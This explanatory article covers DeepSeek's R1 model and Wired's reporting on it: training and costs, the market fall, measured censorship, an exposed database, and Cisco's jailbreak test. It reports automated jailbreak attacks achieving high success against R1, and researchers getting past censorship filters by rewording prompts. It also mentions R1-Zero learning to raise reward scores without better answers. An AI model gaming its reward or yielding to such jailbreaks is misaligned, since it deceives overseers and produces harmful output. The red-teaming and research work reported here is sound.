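# Wired's coverage of DeepSeek and the US-China race in frontier AI

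## DeepSeek's R1 model, the market fall and Wired's first reports

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a free-to-download language model that came close to the best American models in mathematics and programming. A week later US technology shares fell sharply, and the chip designer Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any company had before. Wired, the American technology magazine, had profiled DeepSeek two days before the fall. Its reporters later tested how R1 censors its answers and covered the company's security failures. R1's release also intensified a debate, which continued through 2026, over whether the United States is in a race with China to build the most capable AI and whether limits on chip sales help it stay ahead.

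DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models and set up DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had earlier co-founded High-Flyer. In *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, Carew, Cooper and Banerjee of Reuters reported that corporate records name Liang as DeepSeek's controlling shareholder and that outsiders knew little else about the company. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which Liang said that money had never been the problem and that DeepSeek's main constraint was bans on shipments of advanced chips.

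Those bans are the US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In October 2022 they blocked sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100, the processors that American companies were using to train large models. Nvidia then made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, for Chinese buyers. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which the US also barred in October 2023.

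### What kind of model R1 is

A language model produces text one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and R1 has 671 billion of them. Training starts with a first pass over an enormous body of text, and post-training then shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. DeepSeek had finished the first pass in 2024 for a model named V3. It made R1 by giving V3's base model a different and much more ambitious round of post-training.

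The aim of that round was a reasoning model, meaning a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The American company OpenAI already sold one, o1, but had published little about how it worked. DeepSeek explained its own method in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. For each problem with a checkable answer, the model wrote 16 attempts. A simple program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning sat between the required markers. The training algorithm then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

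$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt therefore gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A right answer gets a higher score on a hard problem than on an easy one, where most of the group is right.

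R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, with more checking and backtracking, although DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of either. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore added several stages. It first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then rewarded it for keeping to one language, and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 samples that covered writing and general questions as well as reasoning. In the last stage, separate models scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek trained the harmlessness scorer on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It used these scorers for only the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer use the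 model learned to get higher scores without giving better answers.

R1 was level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics, scoring 79.8% against 79.2% on the AIME and 97.3% against 96.4% on a broader set of problems. It was nearly level on competitive programming, but trailed clearly on a test of factual recall, at 30.1% against 47.0%, and on one of two tests of practical software work. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China. The common claim that R1 matched o1 is fair for mathematics and competitive programming but overstates its performance on other tasks. Ordinary users still liked R1. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January in the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

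R1 is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them, for example by retraining the model to behave differently. An American company with enough hardware can run R1 on its own machines without sending data to DeepSeek in China, and DeepSeek cannot take the model back. Many news reports called R1 "open source", which is a looser description because DeepSeek did not publish its training data.

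DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1, made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It fine-tuned existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the same 800,000 samples. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop. Some suspected that R1 itself owed its abilities to the outputs of American models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek's researchers denied this in documents accompanying the peer-reviewed version of their paper, published in Nature in September 2025.

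### The $6 million figure

R1's abilities alone would probably not have moved share prices much. The training cost reported in newspapers, "less than $6 million", did move them. That figure comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) and is the cost of training V3, not R1.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments), and each trillion took 180,000 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). That makes 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the company's cluster of 2,048 H800s. Extending the model to handle longer inputs, and a light round of post-training, brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek multiplied that total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each H800. In the revised R1 paper, it made the same calculation for the extra training that turned V3's base model into R1.

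| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, first pass over text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
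| **V3 and R1 together** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The $300,000 that Scientific American's subheading gave as the cost of R1 covers only the last step. Nobody could have made R1 for that sum without a model like V3 to start from.

The V3 report acknowledges the figure's main omission, which is the cost of earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the figure covers only rented chip time, it also excludes salaries, the purchase of the cluster and the cost of serving users after release. There are two smaller gaps. DeepSeek first tried out R1's training on a smaller model using A100 chips, but the R1 total counts only H800 hours. V3's post-training also used outputs from an earlier model in the R1 series, whose cost does not appear to be included in V3's 5,000 post-training hours. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*,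 granted that DeepSeek had worked far more cheaply than its competitors but objected that nobody spends $5.5 million "and out pops r1".

Within those limits, the figure is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to V3's size and the amount of text such a model should need, and estimates that the training would take about 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million. The paper's dollar estimate is lower, at $2.9 million, mostly because it assumes cheaper computing. An estimate of this kind can show that the reported size of the final run is about right, but not how many runs came before it.

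DeepSeek's saving in computing was also real. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model of similar or lower ability, took 30.84 million chip-hours on the H100, a better chip than DeepSeek used. That is eleven times as many chip-hours as V3 took, and a much fairer comparison than the one many people made in January 2025, between DeepSeek's final run and an American company's whole budget. Much of the saving came from V3's "mixture of experts" design, in which only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at low precision and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them.

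DeepSeek also said on its WeChat account that R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than o1, depending on the task. This refers to the price customers pay, which a company can set low for reasons that have little to do with the cost of training.

### The market fall of 27 January

Investors did not react to R1 for several days after its release. AI shares even rallied on Wednesday 22 January, after President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. Over the following weekend DeepSeek's free app passed ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to become the most downloaded in Apple's US App Store. That Sunday the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 began the space race.

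On Monday 27 January Nvidia fell just under 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42 a share. That erased $593 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. NBC DFW noted that the previous record, $279 billion, was also Nvidia's. Carew and colleagues reported that the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, the main index of chip shares 9.2%, and Broadcom, another chip company, 17.4%. Some of the worst losses they listed were outside computing. Vistra, a power company, fell 28.3%, and Vertiv, which builds equipment for data centres, fell 29.9%.

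The losses at power companies show that investors were rethinking how much computing power and electricity AI would need. Share prices had come to depend on the belief that this demand would keep growing, and DeepSeek looked like a counterexample, as Fortune (2025) explained that day. Investors reasoned that if a good model costs $6 million to train, the world needs fewer chips, data centres and power stations. The $6 million figure had been public for a month, but many more people heard of DeepSeek over the weekend.

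Some investors disagreed at once. Daniel Morgan, a portfolio manager at Synovus Trust, called the sell-off an over-reaction because DeepSeek's model was for phones and PCs, while the real money was in chips for data centres. This was a poor argument, because the phone app only sends questions to the full model, which needs a data centre to run. A better argument against the sell-off was that cheaper AI might lead people to use much more of it. Cody Acree, a chip analyst at Benchmark, expected demand for high-performance AI to continue alongside demand for cheap models, and the fund manager Steven Cohen thought DeepSeek was good for the sector because it sped up the move to AI, Nukta reported.

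Nvidia's shares rose 8.9% on the Tuesday, to $128.99, recovering a little over two fifths of their loss. On 18 February they traded above $143, higher than before the fall, and The Japan Times (2025) declared the panic over. Leswing reported in *Nvidia shares hit record* that they closed at a new record, $154.31, in June. By October 2026 the company was worth close to $6 trillion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026), up from roughly $3.5 trillion on the eve of the DeepSeek fall. The shares fell 13% on 12 November 2026, but that was because the chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned.

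### Wired's first reports

Wired's articles appear here and below as other outlets' accounts, interviews with its reporters and the primary documents describe them.

Zeyi Yang, a senior writer at Wired, published *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* on 25 January, the Saturday before the market fall. A notice from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) confirms the title, author and date, and describes the article as placing the company within wider political and economic trends.

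Wired also covered the reaction of DeepSeek's American competitors, though the details here come from other accounts that week. Nukta reported that US developers praised the models but doubted that a cheap alternative had really beaten their own multibillion-dollar technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive for the price and promised "much better models". He also argued that computing power now mattered more than ever, the opposite of what investors had concluded on the Monday, though OpenAI was then raising money to buy a great deal of it. Wired soon published reports on R1's censorship, an exposed DeepSeek database and the model's failure to resist jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give answers it was trained to refuse).

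Yang meanwhile explained the company to general audiences in interviews, including *The Chinese AI startup disrupting the tech industry*, for the Californian public radio station KCRW, and *The DeepSeek Panic*, an episode of Slate's podcast What Next: TBD about whether Silicon Valley and Washington were right to panic. Judging by Nvidia's share price, investors had stopped panicking within three weeks, though by then they also knew that the big technology companies would keep spending on data centres, which had been uncertain in January.

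Much of the press treated DeepSeek mainly as a move in a contest between the United States and China, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Wired made China a regular subject. In the summer of 2025, Yang and a colleague, Louise Matsakis, launched Made in China, a Wired newsletter. Both already specialized in China. Hickey (2025) interviewed Matsakis about the launch in *Numlock Sunday* and had featured each of them before.

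## Wired's test of how DeepSeek censors its answers

Soon after R1's release, users noticed that DeepSeek's app avoided certain subjects. In *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, the advocacy group Human Rights in China collected examples of the app dodging questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, or deleting its own answers. Because R1 is an open-weight model, many people thought they could escape the censorship by running a copy on their own hardware. Wired tested whether they were right. Such a copy would answer freely if the censorship came only from DeepSeek's app, but not if it came from the model's parameters.

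Wired found censorship in both places, according to TechCrunch's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally*. When Wired ran the model locally, its reasoning text included a reminder to "avoid mentioning" events such as the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's violent political campaign of 1966 to 1976, and to focus only on the "positive" aspects of the Chinese Communist Party. TechCrunch also ran a quick check through Groq, an American company that hosts other developers' models. The model readily answered a question about Kent State, the Ohio university where National Guard troops killed four students in 1970, but refused one about Tiananmen Square.

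The two questions make a good comparison because both concern soldiers shooting protesters, so a general rule against violent subjects would have blocked both. But a few questions can show only that some censorship remains outside the app. Later studies measured how much censorship remains, on which topics and in which versions of the model.

### Filtering in the app

DeepSeek describes its application-level filtering (censorship by software around the model) in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*. After each exchange, the software compares the question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, along with eleven written standards. V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them, and the system then decides whether to retract the exchange. Most of the standards concern ordinary harms such as fraud, drugs and self-harm.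 One requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", and another forbids teaching people to bypass network restrictions, which in China would include the state's blocks on foreign websites.

The app shows an answer as the model writes it, so a check that comes afterwards has to delete text the user has already seen. Fortune (2025) reported seeing the app write paragraphs about human rights violations in Xinjiang and then replace them with a suggestion to talk about something else.

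In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied such filters in five Chinese chatbots. They wrote 80 questions with three experts on Chinese censorship and put each one in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They asked all 240 versions five times in March 2025 and decrypted the traffic between browser and server, which let them see text that didn't stay on the screen. DeepSeek's service blocked 88 of the 240 at least once. Baidu's blocked 186, Moonshot's Kimi 117, Alibaba's Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14. The counts varied widely even though the companies are under the same law. DeepSeek's service was running V3 at the time, so its figure describes the service's filter and not R1.

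The filter acted on the question, after a web search, or on the answer. Blocks on the question were consistent across all five attempts. About 62% of DeepSeek's blocks fell on the answer. Across the five services, blocks on the answer varied between attempts because they depended on what the model wrote. DeepSeek's filter regularly removed the answer to "Who is the leader of China?" because a correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name. The browser had usually received most of the text before the filter removed it. Searching the web reduced the share of questions DeepSeek answered, from 88% when it skipped the search to 22% when it completed one. Ablove and colleagues eventually got past every filter by rewording their questions or asking for answers worded differently.

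### China's rules for AI services

The law behind these filters is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026) set out its main provisions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism or harms "the nation's image". Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. Article 21 provides for penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian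 studies.

The Measures require companies to prevent illegal content both by screening it and by retraining their models, which helps explain why DeepSeek's censorship has two layers. Ablove and colleagues argue that training alone is too unreliable for a company under strict legal orders. They asked Qwen five times why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post. One answer described his removal as a normal rotation of officials, and the other four cited the official announcement and reports of an affair. A filter catches some of what training misses, but a company loses control of the filter once others can download the model.

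### Censorship in the model

Post-training changes the model's parameters, so its effects remain wherever the model runs. The most detailed measurement of R1's censorship comes from Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*. They took topics from an archive of 1,965 articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, and gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They discarded questions that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept only those that R1 censored, which left 10,030 prompts.

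R1 answered 97.3% of these questions with a stock statement favourable to China and refused only 2.7%. A test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. R1 skipped its usual reasoning in both cases. These categories leave out slanted answers of the kind Wired saw, in which the model reasons first and mentions what to avoid.

Naseh and colleagues chose prompts that were censored, so the collection cannot show how often R1 censors. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% of the questions on 86. It censored two thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward, the topic with the lowest rate. Post-training had made R1 censor political topics thoroughly, although it refused harmful requests only weakly.

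They also ran the 10,030 prompts through translations and related models:

| Model and language | Share of the 10,030 prompts censored |
|---|---|
| R1, English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| V3, English | 13.4% |
| Six distilled models, English | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| R1 1776 (R1 as retrained by the American company Perplexity), English | 0% |

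R1 and V3 differ only in their post-training. The selection of prompts exaggerates the gap in censorship between them, but a gap this large suggests that the post-training DeepSeek added to make R1 caused most of its censorship. Outsiders cannot identify which stage was responsible without seeing the training data.

The figures for the distilled models help explain why people believed that a local copy was uncensored. Most people who ran "DeepSeek" at home ran one of these small models, because the full R1 is far too large for a laptop. Fortune found the censorship far less consistent in these models. But distillation can also produce a heavily censored model. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples, the resulting small model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science barely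 fell.

A different method found more censorship in one of the distilled models. For *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues built a program that repeatedly prompts a model to name sensitive subjects, then checks whether the model refuses requests about them. The 70-billion-parameter distilled model refused requests in every category of politically sensitive Chinese topics the paper lists, including protests, human rights and Covid-19. The Llama model that DeepSeek had started from refused none of them. The two studies can both be right, because Rager and colleagues searched for any subject that triggers refusals, while the other study measured how often refusals occur across a fixed set of 10,030 prompts.

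### What R1 knows but does not say

R1's training text mentioned the Tiananmen massacre, so missing data can't explain a failure to describe it. Rager and Bau (2025) showed this in *Auditing AI Bias* on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release. By intervening in the model's reasoning text, they got it to describe the protesters' demands, the declaration of martial law and the use of military force, with casualties estimated in the thousands. They also got it to list subjects to avoid, including Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and independence for Tibet and Taiwan. The list was broader in Chinese and covered any misconduct by the government or the Communist Party.

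The detailed account of 1989 is good evidence that R1 had the information. The lists are weaker evidence, because a language model asked for forbidden topics will produce plausible ones whether or not it was trained on such a list. Rager and Bau say they do not yet understand how the lists relate to the model's behaviour. Similarly, the "avoid mentioning" text that Wired found may reflect DeepSeek's training without quoting any instruction from it.

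Comparing R1's reasoning with its final answers avoids this difficulty. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), a study by three researchers at the University of Southern California, did so for the 99 topics that Chinese censors had removed most often. For nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more of the relevant terms than the answer did. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, of the more than 600 sensitive questions in the study, fewer than 2% got no answer, while over 11% got one that did not match the reasoning or the question.

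Pan and Xu got a much higher refusal rate. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, each in 100 separate conversations, and DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of them in Chinese. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts entirely, the highest share of the nine, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model, which Pan and Xu do not name, described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The rates differ this much mostly because the studies asked different questions and counted different things as censorship, so no single percentage describes how censored R1 is.

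### Perplexity's retrained R1

The AI search company Perplexity used R1's open weights to try to remove the censorship. It identified about 300 censored topics and used 40,000 prompts about them, in several languages, to retrain the model. Perplexity named the result R1 1776, after the year of American independence. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the retraining did not reduce R1's overall performance.

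Perplexity's retraining did not fully work for its customers at first. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version and found that the uncompressed model answered questions about Tiananmen, while a compressed copy, which stores each parameter less precisely to save computing, refused them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the uncompressed model but was serving the compressed one. Apparently, the retraining had suppressed the refusals without removing them, and a small loss of precision brought them back. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

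R1 1776's uncensored answers can also be wrong. Naseh and colleagues compared them with answers they had obtained from the original R1 by getting around its censorship. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, acting as judge, rated the original's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, though a language model is an imperfect judge of obscure Chinese history. In one of those cases, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen.

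### Whether other models are any different

Defenders of DeepSeek often reply that every model carries its maker's biases, and there is good evidence for this. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures. The models' attitudes differed by region of origin, and American models also differed among themselves on progressive values. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) found refusals or omissions in all kinds of models, including Western ones, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience.

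Chinese state media also affect American models through their training data. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) reported this pattern for GPT-4o and Claude Opus in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*.

Biased training text cannot fully explain DeepSeek's behaviour, however. Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as biased text would lead one to expect, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger. This larger gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. The study is observational, so it does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 newer models on 50 factually grounded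 criticisms of China. Ten treated them much like any other political claim, while political censorship partly explained the low scores of two Chinese labs.

Yaqiu Wang, a researcher on free expression at the University of Chicago, told ChinaFile that the comparison is a false equivalence, because American restrictions are typically about safety and open to public debate, while China's are imposed by the state and cannot be appealed. American companies do sometimes restrict political speech. For example, X suspended Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after it accused the United States and Israel of genocide in Gaza. But the clearest difference is that Chinese law requires models to protect the nation's image, and no US law does.

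### Whether foreign users care

The censorship does not seem to have put off many users abroad. ChinaFile reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.AI, another Chinese developer, stayed among the ten most-used labs on the model marketplace OpenRouter throughout the second half of 2025. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, explained businesses mostly need a model to answer questions like "Where is my order?"

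The evidence on American companies is mixed. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, said that 80% of the start-ups approaching it used a Chinese open model. The financial company Ramp found that only 0.1% of American businesses subscribed to DeepSeek. Subscription figures exclude companies that run the downloaded model themselves, and start-ups seeking venture capital are not typical businesses, so the true share is probably between the two. Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls* (2026) relays an argument from the policy site East Asia Forum that the restrictions have hurt trust and adoption. Governments that banned the app, though, mainly cited data security.

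Popularity is a poor guide to harm, since users may not recognize a censored answer. The effects also extend beyond politics. DeepSeek's model refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao. White (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Exposes a New AI Weakness*, reported the security company CrowdStrike's finding that R1 writes less secure code when a prompt contains politically sensitive words. In October 2026 the company Hirundo reported that the security of code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder varies with the client named in its instructions. Hirundo publishes a modified version of that model, and anoni.net (2026), in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, found no independent replication of Hirundo's result by 1 November.

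Most of this research depended on access to the model's weights, which DeepSeek may not always provide. *The Open-Source AI Revolution Is Starting to Hit a Wall* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that, under a new policy, DeepSeek will withhold the weights of any model that reaches its highest risk level in areas such as hacking or loss of control, unless further analysis shows that release is safe. People could use such a model only through DeepSeek's filtered service, and nobody outside the company could retrain the model as Perplexity retrained R1.

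## The security findings Wired reported

In the last week of January 2025, Wired reported two separate security problems at DeepSeek. The company had left a database exposed, so anyone on the internet could read users' chats, and R1 gave harmful answers when testers attacked its safeguards. DeepSeek could close the database, but it could not repair the copies of R1 that other people had already downloaded.

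### The open database

On 29 January the cloud security company Wiz disclosed that it had found a DeepSeek database open to the internet with no login. The Stack named the researcher as Gal Nagli. Wiz had listed about 30 web addresses under DeepSeek's domain, most of which served ordinary purposes, such as the chatbot and developer documentation. Two also accepted connections on unusual ports (numbered channels for network traffic), which led to the database. It ran on ClickHouse, a program that companies often use to store logs, and anyone could type queries into a web page and read the results. Wiz found the database "within minutes" of starting.

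One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included chat histories in plain text, secret keys that give programs access to DeepSeek's service, and details of the company's internal systems. One chat can produce many log entries, so the number of conversations may have been smaller. The prompts Wiz looked at were in Chinese, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, though the logs may have held other languages. Wiz thought an intruder might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server, but it did not test this, for ethical reasons.

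Wiz did not know whom to contact, so it wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. Silicon UK reported that nobody answered, but that the database was closed within half an hour. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's technology chief, said it took "less than an hour" in Reuters' *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, cyber firm says*. Luttwak also believed that others had found the data, because it was so easy to find. His guess is reasonable, but Wiz published no evidence that anyone had copied anything.

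Leaving the database open was a serious mistake, but an ordinary one that had little to do with AI. Wiz argued that the immediate dangers of AI services come from such basic errors more than from "futuristic threats". The open database put only users of DeepSeek's own service at risk, not companies running R1 on their own machines.

### The test of R1's safeguards

Two days later Cisco, the American networking company, published a test of R1 that it had run with the University of Pennsylvania. According to Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, Wired was the first to notice the test. Cisco's researchers came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before.

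The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests in categories ranging from chemical weapons to copyright violations. For each request, a program searched for a jailbreak that would get the model to comply. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which it found one. The researchers turned off the randomness in each model's answers to make the results repeatable, and people checked the automatic scoring. The assessment cost less than $50.

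The program succeeded on all 50 requests with R1. The test measured resistance to an attack, so R1 might have refused some of the requests if someone had simply asked.

Cisco put the rates for other models in a chart, and news outlets repeated them unevenly. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the models and gives the lowest rate, 26%, to OpenAI's o1, which Cisco tested in its preview version. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Gizmodo gives 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1. The other two rates are harder to confirm. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", which does not exist and seems to be a mixture of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. *DeepSeek AI Model Shows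 Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing*, from the minor site HackSignal, gives 64% for Gemini, which leaves 86% for GPT-4o. That fits CX Today's remark that R1 did not do considerably worse than Llama and GPT-4o.

With only 50 requests, luck in the draw matters. Suppose the attack works on a share $p$ of all such requests. The chance that it works on 50 out of 50 is $p^{50}$, and this drops below 2.5% when

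$$p < 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.929$$

The 95% interval for R1 therefore runs from about 93% to 100%. The same method gives these intervals for the other models:

| Model | Successful attacks out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 73% to 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 64% | 49% to 77% |
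| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 15% to 40% |

The results are too close to show whether R1 is weaker than Llama. If every model faced the same 50 requests, these two differed on only two of them, and if they were equally weak, the same model would do better on both half the time. The seven-request gap between R1 and GPT-4o is harder to attribute to chance, since with equally weak models the same one would do better on all seven less than 2% of the time. R1 was clearly weaker than Gemini, Claude and o1-preview. These intervals account only for the choice of requests, and a different attack might have produced different rates or even a different ranking.

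Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models". The contrast holds for o1-preview and Claude but not for Llama, the other open-weight model in the test. One reader pointed this out in a comment under Cisco's post.

### Whether cheap training was to blame

Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". These methods were reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error training that produced R1's reasoning), step-by-step self-evaluation and distillation. Cisco added that R1's small budget had reduced its "safety and security".

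The test could not show why R1 did badly, because it compared finished models that differ in almost every way. Its results also count against a small budget as the cause, since Llama took far more computing to train than R1 and did about as badly. Distillation is an unlikely cause too, because DeepSeek used it to make the six smaller models, not R1 itself.

DeepSeek later published a better comparison in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The comparison includes V3, which differs from R1 only in post-training. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on subjects such as discrimination, crime and self-harm. It asked several models these questions directly, then again with jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o judged the answers.

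| Model | Unsafe answers, asked directly | Unsafe answers, with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Jailbreaks worked far better on R1 than on V3, so Cisco was probably right that something in R1's training had weakened its resistance. But both models were cheap, so low cost can't explain the difference. Training for reasoning may have weakened refusals like V3's, or DeepSeek may have done too little safety training afterwards; the comparison doesn't show which. Reasoning models can resist jailbreaks better than R1 did. OpenAI's o1-preview had the lowest rate of successful jailbreaks in Cisco's test, and in DeepSeek's test only the filtered versions of R1 and V3 did better than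 o1, although o1's scores include the effect of any filters OpenAI runs around the model.

DeepSeek described R1's inherent safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. The comparison holds for direct questions, but under jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. The company acknowledged that R1 could be jailbroken into producing plans for explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. It advised anyone building a service on R1 to add a filter like its own.

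DeepSeek also ran HarmBench without jailbreaks. R1 scored 35.0 out of 100 for safety, against 67.0 for V3 and 72.7 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek attributed much of the gap to copyright, because R1 would write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked. R1's visible reasoning also lowered its score, which rose to 58.0 when DeepSeek scored only the final answers. A "harmful" response on this benchmark can thus be anything from song lyrics to help with a weapon, and a single percentage doesn't show which.

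Cisco has a commercial interest in the subject. Its post recommends that businesses buy third-party protection and describes the test as similar to the method in AI Defense, a Cisco product. This is a reason to be careful with its explanation and emphasis. The finding itself holds up well, because DeepSeek reported a rate of 85.9% and had no motive to exaggerate R1's weakness.

### How the result changed in retelling

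Wired's report also covered Adversa AI, a security company that ran its own jailbreaks on R1. DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice president, told Wired that jailbreaks become serious once businesses build models into important systems. Adversa's chief executive, Alex Polyakov, said that "every model can be broken" with enough effort. Tangermann distinguished between Cisco and Adversa when summarizing Wired's report.

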